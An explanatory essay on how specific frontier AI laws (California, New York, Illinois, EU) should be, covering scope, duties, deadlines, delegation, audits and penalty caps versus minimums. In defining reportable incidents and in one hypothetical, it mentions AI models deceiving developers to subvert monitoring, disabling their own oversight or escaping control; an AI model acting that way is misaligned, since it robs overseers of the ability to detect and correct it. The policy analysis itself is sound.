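# Specific or Broad: How Much Frontier AI Laws Should Fix in Advance, and Whether They Should Set Minimum Penalties

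## What frontier AI laws fix and what they leave open

Frontier AI laws regulate the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models. They mainly address rare harm on a very large scale, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack with no human directing it, or escaping its developer's control. In September 2025, California enacted the first such state law in the United States, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and its amended, final version in March 2026. Illinois followed in July 2026 with the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315). The European Union's AI Act, a much wider regulation from 2024, has a chapter on general-purpose models that places its heaviest duties on providers of models with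 "systemic risk".

A legislature writing a frontier AI law must choose how much detail to put in the text. A specific statute sets out what a developer must do, by when and to what standard. A broad statute states a general duty or goal and leaves the developer, a regulator, an auditor or perhaps eventually a court to decide what it requires. Separately, the legislature can cap the penalty a court or agency may impose, and it can also set a minimum that they must impose once someone has proved a violation.

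### Rules, standards and delegation

SB 53 contains both rules and standards. The enacted text, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), gives a developer 15 days from discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. Lawyers call this kind of provision a rule because it settles what the duty requires before anyone acts, as a speed limit does. A report filed on day 16 is late, even if the delay was sensible. The Act also forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it excuses a statement made in good faith that was "reasonable under the circumstances". This exception is a standard, like the duty to drive with reasonable care, because a judge decides afterwards whether the conduct was good enough.

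Delegation means leaving a law's details to a regulator, a developer, an auditor or a standards body. It often accompanies broad legal standards, but not always. Courts can define "reasonable" case by case without any agency rules, and an agency with delegated power can write rules more exact than a legislature would attempt. A statute that looks broad when signed may therefore be quite specific three years later, or it may still lack detail.

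A penalty clause can be tight or loose regardless of how precisely the legislature words the duty. A clause that allows a penalty of up to $1 million sets a ceiling, and the enforcer can choose any amount up to it, including nothing. A clause that required at least $100,000 for each proven violation would set a floor. SB 53 sets an exact 15-day deadline but leaves the penalty for missing it open below the cap. A legislature could also attach a fixed floor to a duty as vague as "take reasonable care".

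Drafters choose between specific and broad wording clause by clause, and they choose separately for scope (who is covered), duty, deadline and sanction. It therefore makes little sense to ask whether a whole Act is specific or broad. The four laws are most specific about scope and paperwork, and least specific about safety measures.

### Scope

The three state laws cover only frontier models, which they define as general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original training run. Most of the duties fall on "large frontier developers", those that, with their affiliates, had gross revenue above $500 million in the preceding calendar year. Both figures recur in the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and in the Illinois General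 Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often with the surrounding sentences unchanged.

The laws also define the harm with numbers. In all three states, a catastrophic risk involves death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The incident must take one of three forms: expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight; or the model's evasion of its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage. These numerical thresholds are part of a broader standard that requires judgment. The risk must be "foreseeable and material", and the developer's conduct must "materially contribute" to the harm, but the laws give no figure for how probable a disaster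 must be before the risk is material.

The definition of a critical safety incident, the event that triggers a report, is tighter. It has four branches:

- someone gains access to, alters or steals a frontier model's weights (the numerical parameters that make up the trained model), and death or bodily injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and that causes death or bodily injury;
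- a model deceives its own developer in order to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

An exact definition also clearly excludes some incidents. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody gets hurt, the first branch does not apply, and the developer owes no report under it. California's Act contains two versions of this branch. Damage to property is enough in the chapter on whistleblowers but not in the chapter on incident reports. A theft that leads only to financial loss could therefore count as a "critical safety incident" when an employee wants to raise it internally, but not when determining whether the company must notify the state.

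Article 51 of the EU text presumes that a general-purpose model has systemic risk once its training passes 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American figure, and it includes no revenue test. Under Article 52, a provider may argue that its model exceptionally carries no such risk, and the Commission, the EU's executive body, may designate a model that falls below the threshold. The Commission may also change the threshold by a delegated act, which is secondary legislation that it drafts and that the Parliament or the member states can block. None of the American state laws gives an agency that power over the 10^26 figure. California's Department of Technology must recommend to the legislature each year, starting by January 2027, whether to update the definitions.

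The EU version puts no figures on the harm itself. *Article 55* on artificialintelligenceact.eu reproduces the definition of systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the most capable general-purpose models and significantly affects the Union market. The effect may come from the models' reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. A risk to fundamental rights can therefore count even if nobody dies. This is much broader than "more than 50 people", and someone will have to decide what it covers.

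### Duties

The central duty in the state laws is to have a frontier AI framework and keep to it. A large frontier developer must write a document that describes how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, publish it on its website, implement it and comply with it. The statute fixes ten topics. The document has to cover:

- the use of national and international standards and of industry best practice;
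- the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk;
- the mitigations that follow from the assessments;
- the review of both before the developer deploys a model or uses it extensively in-house;
- the use of third parties to assess risks and mitigations;
- the updating of the framework;
- the security of unreleased model weights;
- the response to critical safety incidents;
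- internal governance;
- the risks of internal use, including a model that circumvents oversight.

SB 53 specifies in detail what developers must address, but leaves the substance to them. For example, one company might set its threshold for a dangerous model at giving a biology student noticeable help towards growing a pathogen. A competitor might wait until the model can help a trained virologist complete a step at which trained virologists usually fail. The second threshold is far more permissive, but SB 53 doesn't rank the two. Each company must publish its threshold, act on it and be truthful about whether it did. Developers must also describe how they protect their unreleased weights, but the law doesn't set a sufficient level of protection.

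The penalty clause covers failure to publish a "compliant" document, so a developer could be penalized if its framework skipped one of the ten topics or answered it with an empty phrase. New York's text goes slightly further than California's and Illinois's. Those two require a description of how the developer "approaches" each topic, while New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle it. A judge could read "in detail" as a stricter requirement, but it still concerns how fully a safeguard is described, so a long description of a weak safeguard could satisfy it.

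A large frontier developer can also change its framework. It must review the framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days. The statute has no test for whether the justification is good, and the developer does not need approval to weaken its framework.

Besides the framework, the laws require a transparency report before or at the release of a new or substantially modified frontier model. The laws are most specific about this report. Every frontier developer, large or small, must give its website, a way for people to contact it, the release date, the supported languages, the kinds of output, the intended uses and any general restrictions on use. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic-risk assessments, the results, the extent to which outside evaluators took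 part, and the other steps they took under the framework. A company that already publishes a system card, the long technical document that usually accompanies a major release, can include all this information in it. Illinois also requires the summaries to be machine-readable.

For this duty, the statute fixes which languages and dates to list but leaves open how to find out whether the model is dangerous. The developer decides in its framework which tests to run, how much effort to spend on drawing out hidden abilities, and what score is cause for concern. The "extent" of outside involvement can apparently be zero, as long as the developer reports it honestly.

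The EU AI Act takes the opposite approach. Its Article 55 covers few topics and prescribes little paperwork, but it sets substantive duties. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* gives the wording, which requires a provider to evaluate its model under standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks". The provider must also report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. These duties add to those for every general-purpose model, which the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists as technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of the training content.

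In California, the company with the permissive threshold meets its main duty if it publishes the threshold and sticks to it. In the EU it must also mitigate the risks themselves, so the Commission could find its framework inadequate even if the company was honest about it and applied it faithfully. The text of Article 55 therefore sets a more demanding safety requirement, but also a much vaguer one, since "state of the art" and "adequate" are pure standards.

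### Deadlines

Deadlines are the most specific part of these laws, and they differ by state. California gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, while New York and Illinois give them 72 hours. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency.

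The laws also differ on what starts the reporting period, which may matter as much as its length. California's 15 days run from "discovering" the incident. New York's 72 hours run from when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, or learns enough facts to reasonably believe that one has. Illinois uses only the reasonable-belief trigger. Suppose a monitoring team finds logs on a Monday suggesting that a model has been disabling its own oversight, and engineers confirm it ten days later. In New York and Illinois, the developer's report may well have been overdue since that Thursday. In California, the developer can argue that it discovered the incident only when engineers confirmed it, and that it has another 15 days. So a fixed deadline can still depend on a standard, and a dispute about whether a report was late can become a dispute about what was reasonable to believe on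 Monday.

Large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of risks from models they use in-house and have not released. The summaries are due every three months, but in California this interval is only a suggestion, because a developer may substitute "another reasonable schedule" that it chooses itself and communicates in writing. New York and Illinois allow a different schedule only if the state agrees to it.

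The EU Act contains no number at all for serious incidents involving these models. Providers must report them "without undue delay".

### Who supplies the missing content

In California, the developer mostly decides what SB 53's open terms mean. The state holds a company to its own framework but does not dictate its content. The Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and internal-use summaries, reviews the incident reports and publishes an anonymised annual digest. Under its narrow rulemaking power, the office may designate federal laws, regulations or guidance whose incident-reporting requirements are substantially equivalent to California's or stricter, and a developer may then comply by following the federal version. The office cannot use that power to define an adequate test or a sufficient safeguard. Only a court could otherwise settle what the open terms mean, and only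 after the attorney general has brought a case.

New York's RAISE Act gives a regulator discretion. It places an office inside the state's Department of Financial Services, which supervises banks and insurers, and funds it through proportionate charges on large frontier developers. Section 1429 authorises the office to adopt rules "to implement the provisions of this article as needed" and allows it to consider additional reporting or publication requirements, for instance on what follows a critical safety incident. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, interprets the section as authorising regulations that could include such requirements.

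It is uncertain how far the rulemaking power reaches. The examples in Section 1429 all concern information: incident follow-up, sharing plans and protocols, and sending frameworks to the office. A rule requiring developers to disclose their test methods would clearly be similar to these. A rule setting a minimum level of weight security would be harder to defend, because the article doesn't require any particular level, and it is not clear that an agency can turn a duty to describe security into a duty to achieve it. Many possible rules fall between these two. For example, the office could define what it means to describe a threshold "in detail", which would make the framework duty more specific without another vote in the legislature.

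The Illinois Act, which Governor J.B. Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, relies on auditors. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* singles out the annual independent audit as the feature that the California and New York laws lack. The duty to file a disclosure statement and the whistleblower protections start on January 1, 2027, and the framework and audit duties start a year later, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026).

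The audit clause is quite exact about procedure. The auditor and the developer may hold no financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted material, under whatever security protocols the developer needs. The auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied", explain material deviations, assess internal controls and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign the report. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

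Auditors under the Illinois Act check whether a developer complies with the Act's framework section, which mostly refers them back to the developer's own framework. A company that sets weak thresholds and follows them would probably pass. The audit can still be useful, because an outsider with access to the company's files is well placed to notice if staff never did something the published framework promised. The Act calls for audits "consistent with generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't name a body to write such standards for frontier AI. If the auditing profession develops them, it will determine part of what the law requires.

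Illinois's emergency management and homeland security agency has less power than New York's office. The Act's operative sections give it no general authority to make rules. The agency prescribes the form of the disclosure statement, sets fees, and designates federal requirements that can replace the state's. That last power goes further than California's, because compliance with a designated federal scheme counts as compliance with the whole Illinois Act, not just its incident-reporting section. The Act therefore sets a higher standard for designation, and a federal scheme qualifies only if it also requires independent audits at least as strict as the state's.

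In Europe, a code of practice spells out what the law's duties require. Under Article 56, the AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, encourages and facilitates codes that turn the duties of Article 55 into concrete commitments. Article 55(2), in the copy published by the data-protection firm DATUREX, lets a provider rely on a code to demonstrate compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, a technical specification from a European standards body. Once a standard exists, a provider that follows it is presumed to comply with the duties it covers. A provider that follows neither a code nor a standard must show "alternative adequate means of compliance", which the Commission assesses.

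Providers do not have to sign the code, but one that does not sign must persuade the Commission that its methods are as good as the law demands, whereas in California it would write its own test. Unless a court overrules it, the Commission therefore decides what Article 55 means, even where industry and outside experts have drafted most of the detail.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act, Articles 51–56 and 101 |
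|---|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027; framework and audit from January 1, 2028 | Duties since August 2, 2025 |
| Models covered | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Above 10^26 operations | Presumption above 10^25; Commission may designate others |
| Revenue test for the heavier duties | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | Above $500 million | None |
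| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours from reasonable belief | "Without undue delay" |
| Left open | Risk thresholds, mitigations, adequacy of tests | The same | The same | What counts as state-of-the-art evaluation and adequate mitigation |
| Who fills the gap | The developer, through its framework | The developer, subject to rules from the state office | The developer, with an annual outside audit of compliance | Code of practice, later harmonised standards; the Commission assesses other means |
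| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Minimum penalty | None | None; optional $1,000 a day for disclosure-statement failures | None in the Act's own penalty clauses; same optional $1,000 a day | None |

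American law firms disagree about how similar the state laws are. Davis Wright Tremaine considers the three laws substantially harmonised and a de facto national standard. Wiley Rein, writing three months earlier about New York alone, saw "another unique state standard". Davis Wright Tremaine is plainly right about the definitions, since whole paragraphs match. Wiley Rein is closer on the question of who may add to the text later, and the laws could diverge further if New York's office uses its rulemaking power. A company could then face the same ten headings in New York and California but have to write a good deal more under them in New York.

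### Penalties, and whether any of them is a minimum

In California, a large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it fails to publish or transmit a compliant document, makes a prohibited false or misleading statement, fails to report an incident, or fails to comply with its own framework. New York penalizes the same four violations, with a cap of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois uses New York's caps and also penalizes developers that fail to have the required audit done.

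Only the attorney general can seek these penalties. The law firm Wilson Sonsini notes that the New York and Illinois Acts expressly rule out private lawsuits, while California's does not and lets certain employees sue their company over retaliation.

The penalty clauses leave two gaps. None of the three states defines what counts as one violation, so a developer that ignores its framework for a month may have committed one violation or thirty, which would greatly change the maximum penalty. The main civil penalties also apply only to large frontier developers. A company below the $500 million threshold that trains a frontier model must still publish a transparency report and report incidents within the same 15 days or 72 hours, but it does not face those penalties.

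Europe's maximum fine is much higher. Article 101 of the EU AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider up to 3% of its annual worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, if the provider has intentionally or negligently broken its duties, or has refused the Commission information or access to the model. The percentage sets the maximum for providers with turnover above €500 million, so one with €20 billion in turnover could in principle owe €600 million. The American caps do not rise with revenue. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest developer that counts as large, and a smaller share for developers with more revenue.

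All of these amounts are maximums. The California and Illinois clauses come closest to sounding mandatory, because under them a developer in breach "shall be subject to" a civil penalty. A court might read that as requiring it to impose some penalty once the attorney general has proved the violation. But the amount depends on severity and has no minimum, so a one-dollar penalty would satisfy the text, and the attorney general can still choose not to sue. Under New York's clause, the attorney general "may" bring an action, and Article 101 gives the Commission similar discretion.

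Only one provision in these laws sets a sum without the words "not to exceed". Under Section 1428 of the RAISE Act, a large frontier developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York unless it has paid its share of the office's costs and has a current disclosure statement on file, giving its identity, addresses, principal owners and contact persons. After notice and a hearing, the office may levy $1,000 for each day the developer fails to file or to correct false information. It may also collect an amount equal to any unpaid assessment. Section 18 of the Illinois Act repeats the arrangement almost word for word. Both versions apply the penalty to anyone operating a "large frontier model", a term that neither Act defines, though the context suggests it means the models of large frontier developers.

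The clause sets an optional fixed penalty. If the office levies it, a developer 90 days late owes $90,000, and the text has no provision for charging half. There is a case for calling that a minimum, but a minimum penalty is the least that must follow from a proven violation. Here the office "may" levy the sum, or it may accept the late filing and impose no penalty.

Even as a minimum, the $1,000 daily penalty would be small. A full year without a disclosure statement would come to $365,000, less than a tenth of one percent of the revenue that makes a developer large. The attorney general's penalty of up to $1 million is probably the greater risk. The daily penalty is "in addition to" other penalties under the Act, and Wiley Rein's lawyers read the Act as also allowing the attorney general's penalty when a disclosure statement is missing. Making the daily penalty a true minimum would take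 little more than replacing "may" with "shall". No enacted frontier AI law among these four has taken that step, although a federal bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would set a minimum penalty.

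## The case for leaving the detail to developers and regulators

The state laws leave developers to decide how to test a model for dangerous abilities and how much protection is enough. Defenders of broad statutes think a legislature is right to leave those questions open for now, because nobody knows the answers well enough to put them into law and the people who come closest work inside the companies. If a statute prescribed a particular test today, developers would have to keep running it after they had found a better one, and a company that had run it could say it had done all the law required.

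They disagree about who should supply the detail instead. Some would let developers write it and publish it in their own safety plans, much as California does. Scholars call this management-based regulation, which the subtitle of a 2003 article by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer describes as "Prescribing Private Management to Achieve Public Goals". It suits an industry in which companies work in different ways and outsiders can't yet tell which way is best. Its weakness is that a company can write a careful plan that aims for a low level of safety.

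Others would give a regulator a broad mandate and let it write binding rules. Unlike developers, a regulator has no product to sell, and it can hire specialists and demand documents that legislators never see. It can also usually change a rule faster than a legislature can amend a statute, although it may not get around to writing rules in the first place.

American nuclear power is a common example. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) recounts that regulators began with detailed requirements meant to keep the risk of a meltdown acceptable. The requirements were burdensome and did not prevent the accident at Three Mile Island, and from the 1990s the Nuclear Regulatory Commission moved towards broader principles. Those regulators started out knowing more than the industry because the military had developed the technology first. AI regulators start out knowing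 less than the industry, so they have even more reason to be wary of writing detailed rules early. But they also mostly lack the expertise that nuclear regulators could rely on when loosening the rules.

### When a rule is worth writing

A good rule takes a lot of work to write, and in a small industry it may not be used often enough to justify that work. Louis Kaplow (1992) explains the economics in *Rules Versus Standards*. Before a rule can be written, somebody has to find out what conduct the law should require. A standard takes less work to write because it leaves that question to everyone who has to follow it, and again to the official or judge who applies it afterwards.

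Call the extra cost of drafting a rule D, the number of times someone applies it N, and the saving on each application s. The rule is the cheaper choice when

D < N × s

Applications of the law here include court cases and companies working out what the law requires of them. A rule has to be drafted only once, however many companies it covers, so a larger industry makes a rule more attractive.

Suppose a legislature is considering whether to require companies to test how much their models could help with biological weapons. The figures in this example are invented. A detailed rule costs $10 million more to write than a general duty of "adequate testing", because someone must first find out which tests work. Each company saves $100,000 in expert and legal advice every time it applies the detailed rule instead of the general duty, and it applies the rule four times before the tests go out of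 date and the rule needs rewriting.

| Illustrative figures | 10 companies | 3,000 companies |
|---|---|---|
| Applications | 40 | 12,000 |
| Total saving from having a rule | $4 million | $1.2 billion |
| Extra cost of drafting | $10 million | $10 million |
| Net result of writing the rule | $6 million loss | $1.19 billion gain |

The break-even point between a rule and a standard is 100 applications, or 25 companies. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) counts only five to ten firms at the American frontier, so on these figures the legislature should choose the standard. It should write a rule if it is regulating every employer that screens job applicants with software.

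Whether the rule is worth writing for ten companies depends heavily on how much it saves per application, though. A vague duty could be very expensive to interpret when a wrong guess delays the release of a frontier model. If the rule saved $300,000 per application, the ten companies would save $12 million in total, enough to make it worth writing.

These sums also leave out the harm the law is meant to prevent. Kaplow argues that when people can easily find out what a law requires, their conduct is more likely to reflect it. If a rule on testing cut the chance of a $1 billion disaster by 0.6 of a percentage point, that would cancel the $6 million loss in the table, but a bad rule could raise the chance by just as much. So for frontier AI, the cost of drafting a rule probably matters less than whether the drafter knows what the rule should require.

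In a later encyclopedia entry, *General Characteristics of Rules* (2012), he separates how detailed a law is from when someone supplies the detail. A rule can have many exceptions, and a standard can be simple. The common complaint that rules catch harmless conduct and miss harmful conduct is really about crude rules. A legislature could answer it with a more detailed rule, but would need to know more to write one.

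### Sorting the duties one by one

Schuett and colleagues, most of them at the Centre for the Governance of AI in Oxford, ask how specific the duty for each safety practice should be in legislation, agency regulations and voluntary standards. Voluntary standards are technical specifications from bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization.

Four of their questions put an upper limit on how specific a duty should be:

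- How well do experts understand the risk?
- Is it clear what conduct would reduce it?
- How important is legal certainty?
- Do the companies' interests match the law's aim?

Another four help decide who should write the detail:

- Who has the expertise and the information?
- How often will the duty need updating, and how hard is that?
- Do the interests of the body writing the detail match the law's aim?
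- Can the body that delegates the work oversee the one that does it?

They applied these questions to nine practices from a UK government paper of 2023.

| Practice | How specific for now | Who should supply the detail |
|---|---|---|
| Policies that tie safeguards to a model's capabilities | Rather abstract | Developers, with regulators overseeing their policies |
| Model evaluations and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to find flaws) | Rather abstract, even in voluntary standards | Developers |
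| Reporting and information-sharing | Quite specific | Regulators, with advice from companies and civil society |
| Security, including protection of model weights | In between | Regulators and standards bodies, drawing on national security experts |
| Channels for outsiders to report vulnerabilities | Fairly specific for ordinary software flaws, less so for AI-specific ones | Regulators for software flaws; more left to standards bodies and companies for AI-specific ones |
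| Labels or watermarks for AI-generated material | Rather specific where existing standards fit | Standards bodies, with companies' expertise |
| Research on AI risks | Fairly abstract | Government institutes for the priorities; companies, academics and civil society for the methods |
| Preventing and monitoring misuse | Quite abstract | Standards bodies for the objectives; developers for the techniques |
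| Checks on training data | Quite abstract | Developers, perhaps with recommendations from standards bodies |

In Schuett and colleagues' framework, reporting calls for specific requirements because governments already know roughly what to ask for, and companies have commercial reasons to withhold some of it. Evaluation calls for abstract requirements largely because of elicitation, the work of drawing out a model's hidden abilities with prompts, tools and further training. A model can look harmless if the tester does this badly, and developers know best which techniques work on their own models. Schuett and colleagues call the framework "a rather coarse tool" and say they are unsure exactly where many of the practices belong.

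They advise legislators to start with broad principles, such as a duty to reduce risk to an acceptable level, and move towards rules as good practice emerges and regulators gain expertise. In the meantime, regulators and independent experts should closely monitor how developers apply the principles. Regulators would need powers to obtain information and correct a company's practices, and some might work permanently in developers' offices.

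The state laws follow the first half of this advice quite well, since they are exact about reports and general about safeguards. They follow the second half much less. No official in California has the power to reject a company's danger threshold as too permissive. Schuett and colleagues recommend broad wording only with close oversight, so it would be a mistake to cite them in defence of California's law as it stands.

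Their advice also rests on seven assumptions, which they list openly:

- experts understand the risks poorly, and the risks are changing fast;
- many safety practices are still new;
- developers are best placed to improve those practices;
- developers' incentives differ from the public interest;
- regulators have limited expertise and information;
- regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules;
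- developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

If some of these turn out to be wrong, they accept that a more rule-heavy approach may be better.

I think the claim that judging is easier than writing matters most, and the chapter asserts it more than it demonstrates it. The claim is plausible, since a referee can often spot a flaw in an experiment she could not have designed. But an official who doesn't know how to draw out a model's hidden abilities may also fail to notice that the developer hardly tried to find them.

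### Making the developer argue that its system is safe

A regulator could make its job easier by requiring developers to produce a safety case, a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposes borrowing the idea from industries such as nuclear power, petrochemicals and rail, where a regulator must approve the safety case before it grants a licence.

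A safety case has to state its scope, objective, argument and evidence. In one sketch for an AI model, the scope is a release to anyone with a free online account. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least 1,000 people below one in ten million. The argument is that the model lacks the abilities it would need to cause such an event, so the developer has to identify those abilities, set a limit for each and show that the model stays below it. The evidence includes test results, reports from outside testers and a forecast of how much better the model could become with new tools and prompts. The reviewer assumes the system is unsafe until the argument succeeds.

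A safety case would require more of a developer than the state laws do. A company in California can simply state its danger threshold, but in a safety case it would also have to explain why a model just short of that threshold is safe to release.

Buhl and colleagues prefer safety cases to precise rules under six conditions: experts can't say which measures reliably work, rules are hard to change, developers know much more than regulators, the activity is high-risk, there are few developers, and those developers can afford the cost. They think most of these conditions probably hold for frontier AI. They call high risk only "possible", because experts disagree about it, and they are unsure whether the number of developers will stay small. That number matters, as it does in Kaplow's model, because each safety case is slow and expensive to review. With few developers, a regulator may only have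 to review a few dozen.

A company can follow every rule in a rulebook and still release a product with a new danger that the rules don't cover. Safety cases have an underappreciated advantage here, because they fail if nobody knows how to show that a system is safe. Buhl and colleagues say that a sufficiently advanced system should not be deployed in that situation. They expect showing safety to become a real problem, because once models have dangerous abilities, developers can no longer argue that the models are too weak to do harm. In 2024 they saw no well-established way to support the other arguments, such as that safeguards will hold or that the model can be trusted.

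Safety cases have considerable drawbacks. They can be long, technical and partly secret, so outsiders may struggle to check whether the regulator reviewed them properly. Two reviewers may reach different conclusions about the same case, and companies get less certainty than a rule would give them. Buhl and colleagues also admit that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, even in the industries that already use them, although practitioners mostly believe they do.

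They also warn that regulators may develop less expertise if they never have to specify what good practice is. This is a problem for the plan to start with principles and move to rules, which relies on the regulator's expertise growing. It would help if regulators followed their suggestion to use safety cases at the frontier to find out which measures work, then turn those measures into precise rules for later models of similar capability.

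### Regulating the company instead of the model

Even a law with broad duties needs a fairly exact test for who owes them. Ball and Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, would base that test on the company rather than the model. Their sample clause covers any developer that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to do so in the current one.

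They think training compute is a poor guide to danger. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small model from 2024, beat many larger models at coding and mathematics although it almost certainly fell below the 10^26 threshold. Compute is also hard to count. A legislature would have to decide whether to include compute used to generate artificial training data, or compute used in a failed run before engineers restart it. If two states decided differently, the same model could be covered in one and exempt in the other. Company spending changes more slowly than AI techniques do, and generalist legislators can follow it more easily.

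Some risks come from how a company operates or how its models work together, rather than from any single model. A company might guard a valuable algorithm badly and lose it to a foreign government, or fail to notice an employee sabotaging its safety systems. It might also have a very capable agent that lacks information about dangerous pathogens and a weaker model that has it. The two could be more dangerous together than either is alone. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare this with banking, where a failure in a bank's processes can make a safe product risky overnight, so regulators often supervise the whole institution.

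Their approach also avoids the need to define a "new model". Under the state laws, someone has to decide when a modification is substantial enough to require a new transparency report. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have a company report at regular intervals on any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies it has found in the systems it is training, storing or deploying. Between reports, it might also have to disclose major decisions, whatever it calls them.

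The obvious way to evade a spending test is to divide the spending among several subsidiaries. The authors reply that courts and regulators already know how to look through such arrangements, and that an attempt would be easy to spot because there are so few companies at the frontier. But they admit they have no very good answer to the possibility that dangerous abilities will spread to cheap models from small companies.

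The paper takes no position on how demanding or detailed the duties should be, and its structure would fit anything from simple disclosure to the constant inspection that nuclear plants face. It supports a broad statute in a more limited way, by keeping technical detail out of the rule for who is covered and relying instead on an accounting figure of $1 billion.

The heavier duties in the state laws already depend on both a model's training compute and its developer's revenue. Ball and Ramakrishnan regard such mixed tests as a possible step towards their own. But a well-funded start-up that spends $2 billion on research before it has much revenue would meet the Carnegie test and escape the states' heavier duties.

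### Developers know more but have reason to ask less of themselves

So far the argument has relied on what developers know, but a developer that sets itself a strict threshold may have to delay a release while a rival with a looser one goes ahead. Schuett and colleagues accept this, and expect market pressure to make developers invest too little in safety.

They are less sure that it counts in favour of detailed rules. A company that wants to do as little as possible can interpret a broad principle in its own favour, but it can also exploit a detailed rule. They cite Volkswagen, whose diesel cars recognised the official emissions test and ran more cleanly during it than on the road. This is a fair reply to the view that precise wording fixes bad incentives. But it doesn't support letting developers write their own standards, because a company that writes its own doesn't need a loophole and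 can set itself an easy target. Publication lets customers, journalists and employees complain about the target, but it doesn't oblige the company to raise it.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group, wants to use developers' knowledge without letting them decide what is adequate. ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a blueprint for a federal law from August 2026, gives developers "real input" into the standards but reserves the decision for government. It would cover companies that have trained a model with at least 10^26 operations, or started to, and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Each would publish a safety framework covering five areas:

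- chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive threats;
- offensive cyber capability;
- the automation of AI research;
- harmful manipulation;
- autonomy, including loss of control.

This approach begins much like the state laws, with companies filing their frameworks. The regulator then reviews the frameworks together with government testing and independent research, sets binding minimum standards for all the companies, and revises those standards on a fixed cycle. If one company shows that a stronger safeguard works, the regulator can require it of everyone in the next cycle. Developers can still invent better methods, but they can't choose safeguards that fall below the minimum standards.

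ARI also distinguishes between whether a company follows its framework and whether the framework is adequate, which an audit can easily blur. Government examiners would assess both at first. Accredited private firms could later help check compliance, if a good market for that work develops, but the government would always judge adequacy itself. The annual audit in Illinois is mostly limited to compliance.

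A regulator with this much power might also use it arbitrarily. ARI says the Trump administration already acts this way without a statute, regularly preventing model releases "based on unspecified criteria". ARI's blueprint would therefore limit the regulator by law. The regulator could add risk areas but not remove the original five. Senior officials could order a developer to halt dangerous work in an emergency, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The whole law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

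I think this answers the incentive problem better than publication alone, but it has a weakness. Under the blueprint, the regulator may change its technical standards but may never accept a lower safety margin than in the previous cycle. This would help it resist pressure from industry, but it assumes that someone can measure the margin, and the case for broad statutes began from the fact that such measurements are still poor. If the regulator required a costly safeguard early on that turned out to do little good, it might struggle to withdraw the requirement, because critics could say that it was lowering the margin. Defenders of broad laws make much the same complaint about detail in statutes.

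The plan also requires far more from government than California's law does. Federal examiners would have to test models and inspect every covered developer from the start, and ARI accepts that this would take dedicated funding and special hiring powers. A law that lets developers write the details can start working before any examiners are hired, which is probably the best practical argument for it.

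## The case for fixing obligations in the statute

A law that lets developers write the details can start working early, but only because the legislature has put off the hardest decision, which is how much risk the public should accept from a frontier model and what companies must give up to keep it there. Supporters of specific statutes think elected legislators should make that decision in public and write it into the law. They expect clear duties to be easier for companies to follow and breaches to be easier for prosecutors to prove. They also distrust whoever ends up making the decision when a legislature avoids it.

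### Goals and rules of conduct

*Goals Statutes or Rules Statutes* (Schoenbrod, 1982) gives the fullest version of this argument, using the example of air pollution. David Schoenbrod had worked for an environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council, to put the US Clean Air Act of 1970 into effect, but he later concluded that the Act was a mistake.

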